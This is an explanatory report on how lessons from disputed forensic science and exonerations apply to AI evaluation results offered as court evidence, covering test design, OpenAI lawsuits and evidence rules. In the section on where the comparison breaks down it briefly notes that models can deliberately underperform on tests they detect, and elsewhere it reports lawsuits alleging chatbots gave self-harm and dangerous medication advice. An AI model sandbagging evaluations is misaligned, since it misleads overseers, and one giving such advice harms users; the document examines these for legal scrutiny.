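# What Courts' Handling of Disputed Forensic Science Teaches About AI Evaluation Evidence

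## AI test results as evidence, and why forensic science is a useful comparison

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release and publish some of the results. Since 2025, lawyers have cited such results in court filings as proof that a chatbot was dangerous or that its maker took too little care. Judges have long experience with another kind of technical evidence, forensic science, which includes fingerprint comparison, DNA analysis, matching bullets to guns and chemical drug testing. Courts relied on much of it for decades before independent scientists asked how often it was wrong. Their often uncomfortable answers provide checks for anyone who must offer, challenge or rule on an AI test result.

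### Running an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, that ends in a reported result. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. Its staff write or collect test items, in this case questions a patient might type, and choose which version of the model to test. They also fix the test setup, which consists of the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and the scoring method. Then they run the items, keep the replies, and have a person or another AI model mark each reply safe or unsafe. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare systems. Developers usually publish their evaluation results for a released model in a document called a system card.

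An AI test score depends on the whole test setup, including the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that testers can change the measured rate of harm without changing the model, by altering how they try to provoke harmful replies, how they sample, or what they count as harm. A scorer who marks borderline replies as unsafe will find more failures in the same transcripts than a lenient one. For that reason, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI tools, recommends attaching details such as the configuration and model version to every result. Without such details, a court cannot tell which system produced a score or under what conditions.

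### How a forensic finding reaches a jury

Forensic examiners study physical traces to help a court decide what happened and who was responsible. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) explains that an examiner usually takes an object from the scene, such as a spent shell casing, compares it with a specimen from a known source, such as a casing from the suspect's gun, and decides whether the two match. Some of these comparisons rest on instrument readings, as when a chemist compares the components of two paint samples. In fingerprint and tool-mark comparisons, trained examiners judge by eye and apply no numerical threshold for calling a match.

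One side (usually the prosecution in criminal cases) then calls the examiner as an expert witness. The other side may object, and the judge decides whether the evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. In US federal courts, the judge applies the Daubert standard, which requires the method to be reliable and reliably applied. *The Admission of Forensic Science Evidence in Litigation*, a chapter of a 2009 report by the US National Academies, lists the judge's options: exclude the evidence in whole or in part, limit what the expert may say, or let it in. Some judges hold a hearing first, while others rule on the written briefs alone. If the judge admits the evidence, the opponent can cross-examine the expert, call a rival expert and ask for careful instructions to the jury, which decides how much weight to give the finding. Appeal courts review the judge's ruling only for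 abuse of discretion, so the first decision matters a great deal.

### Two places where AI results serve as proof

Courts already see evidence that AI systems produce, such as face-recognition matches. Much of *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the standard scientific manual for US judges, covers this kind of evidence. An evaluation result is different because it is evidence about the AI system itself.

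Either side in a lawsuit may want to use AI test results as evidence. A plaintiff can use a bad score to show that the product was defective, or that the developer knew of a danger and released the product anyway, and can point to missing tests as a sign of carelessness. The developer can use a good score to show reasonable care. According to Kaur, regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as the main factual basis for oversight decisions, and developers run and publish most of those evaluations. Regulated companies therefore often supply the evidence of their own compliance. No opposing lawyer cross-examines the person who ran the test, so agency staff have to find the weak points themselves.

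The clearest use of test scores in a lawsuit so far is in the case that Matthew and Maria Raine brought against OpenAI in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* cites OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from the system card of a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100 percent in the category of self-harm instructions when testers asked a single harmful question, but 73.5 percent when they held conversations of several rounds. The Raines argue that OpenAI had tested for the wrong situation, and they quote its admission, published on the day they first sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." This is one party's reading of a system card, and a defence expert would ask whether the two tests differed in anything besides length, such as how hard the questions were. OpenAI's own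 defence, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported it, relied on the chat history, in which ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

Much of the technical material in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI comes from outside testers. The state cites a study in which people who used AI to diagnose themselves were wrong as often as people who didn't use it, and a psychiatrist's test in which, 90 percent of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager staying in her bedroom for a month. That figure covers a group of chatbots including ChatGPT, so it is not a failure rate for ChatGPT alone. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing from months to one week so that it could release the model a day before a rival Google product.

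Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints in two days in October 2026, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. The states accuse OpenAI, among other things, of rushing from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing, and Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The states also allege dangerous medical advice, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety by June, according to Fortune (2026). A subpoena can reach test records that never appeared in a system card.

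These accusations, investigations and defences include no ruling on whether a contested evaluation was sound, and Baker and Hobart described the case law on AI as limited. Such a ruling may come soon. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the judge in an earlier suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, let most of the family's claims proceed. A case that survives that stage can go on to expert testimony. A lawyer who needs a precedent can search the current dockets, starting with the coordinated California proceeding, No. 5431, which already includes many of the private suits against OpenAI.

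### Why forensic science is a fair comparison

A juror can judge whether an eyewitness stood close enough to see, but has no way to tell whether 98 percent on a safety benchmark is a good score, and the judge may not know either. The National Academies committee found that judges and lawyers often lacked the scientific expertise to evaluate forensic evidence, and that courts kept relying on it without fully understanding its limits. Baker and Hobart think judges can handle AI evidence without being coders if they know which questions to ask.

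The people who run the tests also tend to have a stake in the result. Many crime laboratories work for the police and prosecutors who need a match, and AI developers test products they are about to sell. Even an honest tester with a stake can do harm if nobody presses for an error rate, which is how often a method gives a wrong answer when the right answer is known. Albright and colleagues recount a judge's caricature of the old forensic witness, who claims an error rate of zero because every defendant he testified against was convicted. For most of the twentieth century, they write, examiners in the pattern-matching fields offered their experience as proof of their accuracy. OpenAI made a similar claim, according to the *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in a suit over ChatGPT's medical advice. It said that over a hundred experts, some of them in healthcare and psychology, took part in testing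 before GPT-4o's release. Neither the number of experts nor an examiner's years of service shows how often the answers were wrong.

Forensic science is a closer comparison for AI evaluations than drug trials, which Kaur draws on. Early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, the rules came to require trials of adequate size, with plans registered in advance, and a drug company has to meet those requirements before it can sell a drug. Most forensic methods reached the courtroom without any such step, and judges had to sort the sound ones from the unsound afterwards. AI evaluations are also arriving without a required check beforehand.

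### Where the comparison breaks down

The differences matter as much as the likeness, and some of them favour AI evidence.

- A forensic finding usually concerns one past event. An evaluation estimates a general tendency, such as how often a model gives unsafe replies over many conversations. In a lawsuit about a single conversation that estimate bears on whether the product was defective or the testing careless. It says little about what happened, which the saved chat often shows word for word.
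- A laboratory may use up a stain in testing it, and then nobody can repeat the test. Anyone with access to a model can run it again thousands of times, but only while that version exists. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*. When a family sued over a fatal overdose, a company spokesman replied that the chats took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, as reported in Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Withdrawing a model from the public does not mean deleting it, so plaintiffs should ask early whether the company kept a copy.
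- Fingerprints stay the same for life, and a court can carry much of what it learns about comparing them into the next case. AI products change with every update. Baker and Hobart expect courts to have to examine each system on its own facts, even as precedents accumulate.
- A stain cannot react to a test, whereas an AI model may. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect. Researchers call this recognition of a test evaluation awareness.
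- The cost of a mistake lands on different people. When a crime laboratory errs in the prosecution's favour, an innocent person may go to prison. When a developer's evaluation errs in the developer's favour, an unsafe product stays on sale and an injured user may lose the suit. Strict rules of admissibility protect the accused in a criminal trial. In an AI case the same rules could shield the developer, by keeping out the tests that a plaintiff has paid for.

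### The worked case

This report applies each check to the same invented lawsuit. A man has a long conversation with a general-purpose chatbot about his health and his medicines. The early replies are cautious, but late in the conversation the chatbot gives him harmful advice about his medication. He follows it, is badly hurt, and sues the developer. In its defence, the developer produces an evaluation report showing no unsafe replies in 300 short test conversations. The developer's own staff ran the test on an earlier version of the model than the one the man used. At the outset, his lawyer knows nothing more about the report.

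Real plaintiffs have alleged much the same. The *Winters Complaint* describes months of chats in which ChatGPT set out dosing schedules and approved combining two antidepressants with little warning about side effects. It includes a graph of how often ChatGPT told the user to see a healthcare professional, and alleges that those disclaimers disappeared as he came to rely on it. If that is right, a test of short conversations would have tested the model only when it was most careful.

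The developer's report still has some value. By Kaur's calculation, a model that gives harmful replies one time in a hundred would get through 299 independent test prompts without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. The clean result is therefore fair evidence that the earlier version failed in fewer than one in a hundred short conversations of the kind its staff wrote. It cannot show that the rate was zero. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the same point about a legal research assistant that produced 200 memos in which every citation could be traced. A model that failed once in a thousand conversations would complete 300 of them without a failure about three times in four. According to OpenAI figures reported by Insurance Journal, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health each day. On a product of that size, one failure for every thousand users would affect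 40,000 people a day.

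## What the exoneration record shows about how technical evidence fails

Much of what is known about how technical evidence fails in court comes from exonerations, in which officials clear a convicted person. The main American list is the National Registry of Exonerations, run by researchers at three universities. Its main database begins in 1989, the year DNA testing first cleared a prisoner. Cole, Meterko and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Contribution of Forensic and Expert Evidence to DNA Exoneration Cases* that the registry's entry rules are deliberately strict. Officials must have lifted every legal consequence of the conviction, at least partly because of new evidence of innocence. Many innocent people never qualify, such as prisoners who plead guilty without conceding guilt in exchange for release.

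### What the Registry has counted

In August 2026, *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) put the running total at 3,797 exonerations. The Registry found false or misleading forensic evidence in 1,100 of them, or 29 percent. Perjury or false accusation was more common, at 65 percent, and about four in five cases had more than one contributing factor.

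The forensic label also covers testimony that was literally true. An analyst told the jury that a hair on the shirt of Steven Avery, whom DNA later cleared of rape, was consistent with the victim's hair. Nobody has disproved that, but Cole and colleagues count the testimony as misleading because the analyst gave no figure for how many other people's hair would have fitted equally well. They do not count testimony as misleading when an expert says that a blood type matches and correctly adds that 40 percent of people share it.

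The share of exonerations involving false or misleading forensic evidence rose from 28 percent in 2024 (44 of 158) to 40 percent in 2025 (39 of 97), according to Registry figures reproduced in *April 14*, a post by Harold Levy (2026) on a blog about forensic error. The number of forensic cases fell by five, but the share rose because all other exonerations fell much faster, from 114 to 58. Yearly totals also depend on clusters that have little to do with laboratories. In 2022, for instance, 99 people in Cook County, Illinois, were exonerated of drug crimes in a scandal over police officers who planted drugs and guns.

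The 2025 figures will change as the Registry learns of more cases. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* originally listed 42 forensic cases among 147 exonerations (29 percent) for 2024, and researchers have since found eleven more exonerations from that year. The 2025 report still prints 29 percent for 2024, although its updated counts give 28 percent. The figures also go by year of exoneration and include old convictions, so a lawyer who cites the 40 percent as a measure of today's crime laboratories is misusing it. Subramanyam Vedam, one of the 39, first went to prison in 1983, and his lawyers won his release after finding mistakes in an expert's analysis of bullet wounds.

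### Morgan's study of 1,391 examinations

The Registry's label does not identify what went wrong. John Morgan, an independent consultant, reviewed 732 cases that carried the label to find out, and his results appear in the National Institute of Justice's *The Impact of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence on Wrongful Convictions* (2023). The cases included 1,391 forensic examinations in 34 disciplines. He found an error connected with the forensic evidence in 891 examinations and judged the other 500 valid. In 97 of the cases, about one in eight, he found no forensic error, despite the label.

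Morgan sorted the errors into five types:

1. A forensic report misstates the scientific basis of the examination, for example by leaving out information.
2. An examiner links a trace to the wrong source or puts a substance in the wrong class. Morgan calls these errors of individualization or classification.
3. A witness presents the result wrongly at trial, deliberately or not, for example by giving it too much statistical weight.
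4. An officer of the court makes the error, as when a judge admits faulty testimony over an objection.
5. Somebody fails to collect, examine or report evidence that could have proved something, or loses it.

The rates differ widely between disciplines. These are the ones with more than 30 examinations:

| Discipline | Examinations | With any error | With a wrong identification or classification |
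|---|---|---|---|
| Seized drugs | 130 | 100% | 100% |
| Bite marks | 44 | 77% | 73% |
| Shoe and foot impressions | 32 | 66% | 41% |
| Fire scene investigation | 45 | 78% | 38% |
| Medical evidence of child sexual abuse | 64 | 72% | 34% |
| Blood spatter | 33 | 58% | 27% |
| Serology (mostly blood typing) | 204 | 68% | 26% |
| Firearms | 66 | 39% | 26% |
| Medical evidence of physical child abuse | 60 | 83% | 22% |
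| Hair comparison | 143 | 59% | 20% |
| Fingerprints | 87 | 46% | 18% |
| Fibres and other traces | 35 | 46% | 14% |
| DNA | 64 | 64% | 14% |
| Pathology (cause and manner of death) | 136 | 46% | 13% |

Morgan started with exonerations that the Registry had already marked for bad forensic evidence, so none of these percentages is the kind of error rate a court needs. The 46 percent for fingerprints doesn't mean that examiners get nearly half of their comparisons wrong, because the sample left out the thousands of routine comparisons in sound convictions. Conversely, an AI developer could get an error rate that is too low by testing its model only on the kind of conversations it handles well.

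In 129 of the 130 drug examinations, the error came from test kits that police use in the field. The other error came from a laboratory. Bite-mark examiners did badly because almost all were outside consultants, whom no forensic organisation supervised. Bite-mark testimony helped to convict Jimmie Duncan of a crime that never happened, according to the Innocence Project's *Jimmie 'Chris' Duncan Is Released After 27 Years on Louisiana’s Death Row*.

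According to the National Institute of Justice, most of the errors were not wrong identifications or classifications by forensic scientists. Based on the percentages in the table, about half of the flawed examinations included a wrong identification or classification, but the share drops to about four in ten without the drug kits, which were used by police. The other examinations had different errors, often in the testimony. For example, serologists failed to collect reference samples, and gunshot-residue experts often did not explain that residue can pass from one person to another.

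Morgan attributed nearly all the fingerprint errors to fraud or to uncertified examiners who broke basic rules, but other research found errors of a different kind. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* (Cole and Schamp, 2026) examined 218 exonerations with fingerprint evidence and found 79 in which expert opinion changed at some point. Twelve of these were wrong identifications. In 23, examiners had failed to identify the person who left the print, and in 12 more, a report that would have excluded the defendant never surfaced. Fraud or incompetence is a poor explanation when nobody managed to match a print until a later search.

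Good credentials did not prevent errors either. Researchers at the National Registry of Exonerations studied 151 exonerations in which a death investigation had contributed to the conviction (*NRE Newsletter August 2024*, 2024). UC Irvine's *doctored results* reports that board-certified forensic pathologists, the most qualified people in that field, had a part in 61 percent of the cases. A certificate therefore cannot replace evidence of accuracy, though the figure does not show that certified pathologists are worse than others, since they may also carry out most of the autopsies that matter in court.

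### Contributing factors are not causes

Even the basic count depends on judgement. Gerald LaPorte's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* (National Institute of Justice, 2017) compared two lists of the same 342 DNA exonerations. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA tests to free prisoners, blamed forensic science in 157 of them, and the National Registry of Exonerations blamed it in 133. Cole and colleagues, who come from both organisations, then spent five years settling the differences. They reviewed 46 disputed cases and counted 39 as forensic. In the end, they blamed forensic science in half of 375 DNA exonerations, a larger share than either list had shown.

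They regard even that as an undercount, because new information about a case usually turns up more problems. They are probably right, though part of the count comes from a wider definition. The Registry changed 28 cases from "no" to "yes" after the Innocence Project had counted them. In 14 of these it had lacked information, and in 13 it had decided to include things it previously left out, such as lie detectors, a dog's reaction or testimony that hairs were "consistent".

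The definition also leaves out some serious failures. In North Carolina, DNA tests excluded five suspects in one murder, but the results never reached their lawyers and all five pleaded guilty. Cole and colleagues count this as misconduct by the prosecutor, because they have no evidence that the laboratory hid the results. If the laboratory had hidden them, they would have counted the cases as forensic.

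A harder problem is that every case on the list ended in a wrongful conviction, so there is no comparison group to show whether bad forensic evidence caused the convictions. Equally poor evidence may have appeared just as often in trials where juries acquitted innocent people. LaPorte also found that forensic science was the only listed factor in just three of the 133 cases. To provide a comparison, the political scientist Jon Gould and colleagues added a control group of "near misses", innocent defendants who were acquitted or had their charges dropped. Ten factors separated the convicted from the near misses, including misinterpretation of forensic evidence at trial, a weak defence and evidence that prosecutors withheld. That comparison is better support for the claim that forensic evidence matters than any count of exonerations.

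The injured man in the worked case faces a similar problem. Even if his lawyer proves that the developer's report on 300 short conversations was misleading, the man must still show that a better test would have changed what the developer released, and that the change would have prevented his injury.

### Why few exonerations do not prove a method sound

DNA testing could expose old errors because it was a separate and much more discriminating way to identify who left a stain, which the earlier evidence had also been used to do. But it can expose errors only in unusual cases. According to Cole and colleagues, the culprit must leave enough genetic material to analyse, and everyone must agree that whoever left it committed the crime. The material must not have been adequately tested before the trial, somebody must still have the sample after the conviction, and a new test must give a clear answer.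 A rape by a single stranger can meet all these conditions, but a shooting across a street almost never does, so a mistaken bullet comparison in such a case may never come to light.

DNA exonerations are few. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University recently added 80 cases to its database and now lists 455. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 644 because it counts any case in which DNA testing played a part. Forensic evidence contributed to the wrongful conviction in half of the DNA exonerations on the Innocence Project's narrower list, but in only 18 percent of the Registry's non-DNA cases. Part of the reason is that prosecutors were likely to use forensic evidence in cases with a testable stain.

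LaPorte observed that 83 percent of the 133 convictions he studied came before 1991 and only two after 2000, and suggested that laboratory accreditation might help to explain the decline. Cole and colleagues answered that DNA exonerations of every kind had declined, because police now test a rape suspect's DNA before anyone files charges. When they looked at all 723 forensic exonerations, with or without DNA, 277 (38 percent) came from convictions after 2000. Their explanation is the better one, since earlier DNA testing accounts for the decline and errors continued in cases without DNA.

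The number of known fingerprint errors depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them. LaPorte's 133 cases included only one with faulty fingerprint evidence. Cole and Schamp searched the whole Registry and found a dozen wrong identifications, plus one that nobody has officially acknowledged. Jimmie Gardner went to prison for attacks in a house he said he had never entered, after examiners matched his fingerprint to one on a vase there. His blood type did not match the attacker's. He went free when investigators exposed the blood analyst's fraud, but no one ever rechecked the print. The state did not want to uncover a second error in the same case, and Gardner had nothing more to gain in the criminal courts.

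Appeals offered little protection against wrongful conviction. Toglia and colleagues report that only 28 of the first 200 people cleared by DNA had won any relief on appeal.

Wrongful convictions based on faulty computer evidence can also be recorded under a category other than forensic evidence. In England and Wales, prosecutors relied on Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to convict people who ran Post Office branches. Toglia and colleagues attribute 97 of the 420 wrongful convictions in that country's registry to the scandal. They report how often each contributing factor appears with and without those cases, and the difference implies that researchers classified almost none of the 97 under forensic evidence and about 90 under inadequate disclosure. A count limited to forensic evidence would therefore miss nearly all of the Horizon convictions, the closest British parallel to a dispute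 over AI evidence.

### What could expose a wrong AI evaluation

A safety benchmark that no court has found misleading may just be one that nobody could check. AI evaluations have no equivalent of a stored biological sample that can be DNA tested later, so a challenger has to find some other independent evidence of whether the result was right.

If an outside expert reran the same 300 conversations on the same version of the chatbot, the rerun would reveal a miscounted score or a lenient scorer. But every conversation would still be short, so the rerun would also miss any failure that appears only in longer ones. It is more like a second opinion on a fingerprint than a DNA test. Cole and Schamp's data can show when two examiners disagree, but not who left the print.

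Stored conversations with real users are closer to DNA evidence, because the testers did not write them. Suppose doctors who have not seen the developer's score review a random sample of 1,000 long conversations about medicines and find unsafe advice in 30. The developer's clean result might still be accurate for short conversations with the older version, but it would no longer be useful evidence of how the product treats people like the injured man. His own chat could not discredit the result in this way, because 300 clean tests never ruled out an occasional failure.

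The conditions for a DNA exoneration have rough equivalents here. The company must have kept the conversations, the records must show which version of the model replied, and the doctors must agree on what counts as unsafe. Using the conversations also raises a privacy problem that a crime-scene bloodstain seldom does, because the other users are not part of the lawsuit. The developer also controls the evidence that could prove it wrong.

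Harm that occurs in use does not depend on anyone's scoring, but it is hard to count. Many people who get bad advice will ignore it, or recover without telling anyone. A doctor who treats a patient for an overdose may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Reported injuries therefore give a minimum number of failures but not a failure rate. They are most useful for deciding which stored conversations to sample.

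### The same errors in an evaluation report

Morgan designed his five types for crime laboratories, so applying them to AI is an analogy. They are still useful for questioning the developer's report, because most of them concern something other than the score.

The report may misstate its own scientific basis. For example, 300 short questions from the developer's staff can't support a heading such as "medical safety", so a court should first ask what the test measured. Leaving out the model version or the test setup is the same type of error.

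The closest match to a wrong identification is an unsafe reply that the scorer marks as safe. An AI model used as the scorer resembles the police drug kit, a quick test that needs confirmation. Small error rates in the scorer matter less than one might expect, but large ones can make a clean result unreliable. Kaur's figure of a 5 percent chance that a model failing one time in a hundred gets a clean result assumes a perfect scorer. If the scorer misses half of the unsafe replies, the chance rises to about 22 percent. The man's lawyer should therefore ask for the replies themselves and have a clinician mark them again.

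Testimony can be wrong even when the test was sound. In Kenneth Waters's case, an analyst correctly reported that a fingerprint was not his, but a police officer told the grand jury that there were no usable prints. A developer's expert makes a milder version of the same error by reporting "no unsafe replies in 300 short conversations" as "the chatbot is safe," and so does a company lawyer who makes that claim in closing argument.

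Judges can also make errors. One judge might admit the developer's report as proof about the version the man used, even though the staff never tested that version. Another might exclude his expert's test of long conversations because the method is new, but admit the developer's test, whose method is equally unproven.

Poor evidence handling may be the most important type of failure for AI, because it includes tests that were run but not reported. In the North Carolina murder case, the laboratory and the prosecutor were separate bodies, so it made sense to ask which of them had withheld the DNA results. With AI, the same developer runs the test, writes the report and defends the lawsuit. If its staff also tested long conversations and found that the model gave unsafe advice, perhaps nobody outside the company will know. Poor handling can also spoil a reported test, for instance when the test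 questions end up in the model's training data.

Morgan's list doesn't include cases where a jury hears a sound result and disregards it. Cole and Schamp found 19 exonerations in which undisputed fingerprint evidence pointed strongly to the defendant's innocence and the court convicted anyway. In one, a bloody palm print on the victim's bedroom wall belonged neither to her nor to the accused, Timothy Bridges, but the police had three informants who said he had confessed. A plaintiff with a careful test of long conversations could lose the same way if jurors find the developer's 300 clean replies easier to understand.

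## Choosing the legal standard the result must meet

Before jurors can misread a test result, a judge has to admit it as evidence. The rule the judge applies depends on the court and on whether the result comes from an expert, a company document, a government agency or a machine.

### From general acceptance to Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion of an early lie detector test from James Frye's murder trial. An expert would have testified that Frye's blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. The judges held that a scientific technique must win general acceptance in its own field before courts admit it. This standard is hard to apply because courts must define the field. Firearms examiners accept firearms examination, and if the field for AI evaluations means companies that build chatbots, nearly every common benchmark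 will pass. New York still follows *Frye*, and in 2020 its highest court held that a trial judge should have called a hearing on DNA software that the city's own laboratory had developed. The court reasoned that support had to come from people with no professional interest in the software.

The Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts in 1993. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* concerned two children with serious birth defects, whose families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Court told trial judges to examine an expert's method themselves and suggested five considerations, none of them decisive. A judge could apply them to an AI evaluation as follows:

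- Has anyone tested the method? A tester can try an evaluation on models with known failures and see whether it finds them.
- Has the method gone through peer review and publication? Publishing a system card is not peer review, although the benchmark behind a score may have passed it.
- What is the error rate? In the worked case this includes how often the scorer marks an unsafe reply as safe.
- Do written standards control how people use the method? A test setup that staff fixed in advance counts in its favour. Case-by-case decisions about borderline replies count against it.
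- Do others in the field accept it? Frye's whole test survives as one factor.

When the Bendectin case returned to the lower court in 1995, the judges also considered whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. The families' experts had not, and the families lost. This factor gives a developer that tested before being sued an advantage over a plaintiff who paid for a test afterwards.

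*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows how a judge can exclude an opinion without rejecting the data behind it. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive doses. Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. The Court held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered," and that appeal courts should defer to such a ruling. The same objection will apply to many AI evaluations, including the developer's report on short conversations if it is offered as proof about long ones.

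In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. A passenger had died after a minivan's tyre burst, and the family's expert blamed a defect from looking at and feeling the tyre. The justices upheld the trial judge's finding that this expert could not reliably use his approach to explain this failure, though they did not reject inspection by eye in general. They expected experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. A developer therefore cannot escape scrutiny by describing its testing as engineering judgement. The injured man's lawyer can also ask the developer's expert whether the company relies on 300 short conversations for its own release decisions.

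Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence puts these duties in writing. Since December 2023 its text has required the proponent, the side offering the expert, to persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The testimony will help the jury.
2. It rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

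The burden was already the law, but Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. In May 2026 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposed writing the same burden into Rule 104(a), which covers a judge's preliminary decisions generally. The opponent of an AI evaluation can cite the amendment against the familiar argument that any flaw in the test "goes to weight". If the flaw concerns whether the method was reliable or fitted the case, the judge has to decide that question first.

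Many AI suits are in state courts, which have their own rules on expert evidence. The coordinated proceeding against OpenAI is in California, where judges ask whether new scientific techniques are generally accepted and must also exclude any speculative expert opinion. Illinois and Pennsylvania keep versions of Frye, and Florida moved to Daubert in 2019. Lawyers should therefore determine which court's rule applies before paying anyone to design a test.

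### How a result gets into court

A plaintiff can quote a system card in a complaint, as the Raines did, without meeting any of these standards, because a complaint contains allegations, not evidence. The standards start to matter at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case that lacks proof, and again at trial.

A test result usually comes into evidence through an expert witness, who explains the test and defends it under Rule 702. Either side can call an expert, and the other side can cross-examine that expert about any part of the test.

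A plaintiff often has an easier way to get a developer's test results admitted. Judges normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it states is true. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when the other side offers them against that party. The drafters also freed such statements from the usual limits on opinions and the usual requirement of first-hand knowledge. The injured man's lawyer can therefore offer the developer's report against the developer without proving that the test was reliable. Messages from the developer's engineers about their work usually qualify too.

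The developer cannot use this exemption for its own report, so it needs an exception to the hearsay rule, most likely the one for routine business records. A judge can still exclude records that the company prepared for a lawsuit or that look untrustworthy. Either side can also offer a document for some purpose other than proving that its contents are true. If a crude internal test found unsafe advice in long conversations, the man's lawyer can offer the results to show that the company had a warning.

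Courts admit government reports unusually readily in civil cases. Under Rule 803(8), findings from a legally authorised investigation are admissible unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. In a 1988 case about a Navy plane crash, the Supreme Court held that this covers investigators' opinions and conclusions as well as facts. A federal agency's evaluation of a chatbot could reach a jury this way, and the opponent should check whether the agency ran its own tests or repeated the developer's figures.

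A party may also offer machine output, such as a log, score or chart, with only a technician to say where it came from. Rule 902(13) lets a written certificate establish that a record is authentic, but an authentic record can still contain a wrong answer. Hearsay law offers little help because it covers statements by people. In the worked case, the marks on the 300 replies are human statements if clinicians made them. But if another AI model marked the replies, no person judged them, and a technician could present the total score without knowing how often that model errs.

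Agencies face fewer of these obstacles. Federal regulators can generally consider evidence that a court would exclude as hearsay, and Rule 702 does not bind them.

### Speaking for a test that someone else ran

The person who presents a result is often not the person who produced it. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who tested the suspected drugs had left the laboratory, and a colleague, Gregory Longoni, testified in her place from her notes. The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for the defendant, according to Law360. The Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. If a substitute expert's opinion holds up only if the absent analyst's statements are true, the jury is in effect hearing from the analyst, whom the defendant cannot cross-examine. The justices left open whether her notes were "testimonial", which roughly means made for use in a prosecution.

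Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably would. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) noted that many lower courts now read *Smith* as forbidding experts to rely on a testimonial report, a reading that conflicts with Rule 703. According to Furman, most courts take this view. The committee postponed any amendment because the Supreme Court will probably settle the question.

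Two Massachusetts cases show the practical effect. In the first, Elana Gordon was accused of passing the drug Suboxone to a prisoner. Justice Wendlandt noted in the opinion that the only analyst who had done the testing no longer worked at the crime laboratory. The state's highest court held that prosecutors violated Gordon's rights by presenting the results through the analyst's former supervisor (Manganis, 2025, *Substitute Expert Testimony Is Hearsay, Mass. Justices Rule*). A year later, in September 2026, the state's intermediate appeals court vacated a 2023 manslaughter conviction because substitute DNA analysts had relied on another employee's work (Law360, *Manslaughter Verdict Vacated Over DNA Analysts' Testimony*).

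The confrontation right protects only people accused of crimes, so it would not stop the developer's expert from relying on a test by its staff. The same worry still applies in a civil case, because an expert who only repeats a colleague's conclusion adds nothing that the jury can test. Judges can exclude such testimony under the ordinary rules. The man's lawyer should identify whoever wrote the questions and whoever chose the scorer, and question them under oath before trial. If prosecutors use an AI evaluation in a criminal case, the defence should raise both hearsay and confrontation, as the law professor Richard Friedman advised in Law360's discussion of *Smith*. An evaluation that a developer ran before any investigation is less likely to count as testimonial than one that prosecutors ordered.

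### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have spent three years on how to treat machine output that no expert presents. They published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. As *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) explains, it would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The rule was meant to stop parties from avoiding scrutiny by not calling an expert.

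Critics feared that the proposed rule would encourage unreliable evidence. NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, argued that it gave prosecutors a reason to drop experts, who are expensive, and left judges to assess a machine without help. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) agreed that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. The two groups seldom agree, and their shared objection is hard to dismiss. Others called the phrase "machine-generated" too broad, or the exception for "simple scientific instruments" too vague. One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) complained that judges would have to adapt language about human experts to models and algorithms.

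Supporters of the rule included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which wanted AI output to face the same scrutiny as human experts. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule without changes, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, thought the criticism at the January hearings was constructive enough to improve the rule's chances.

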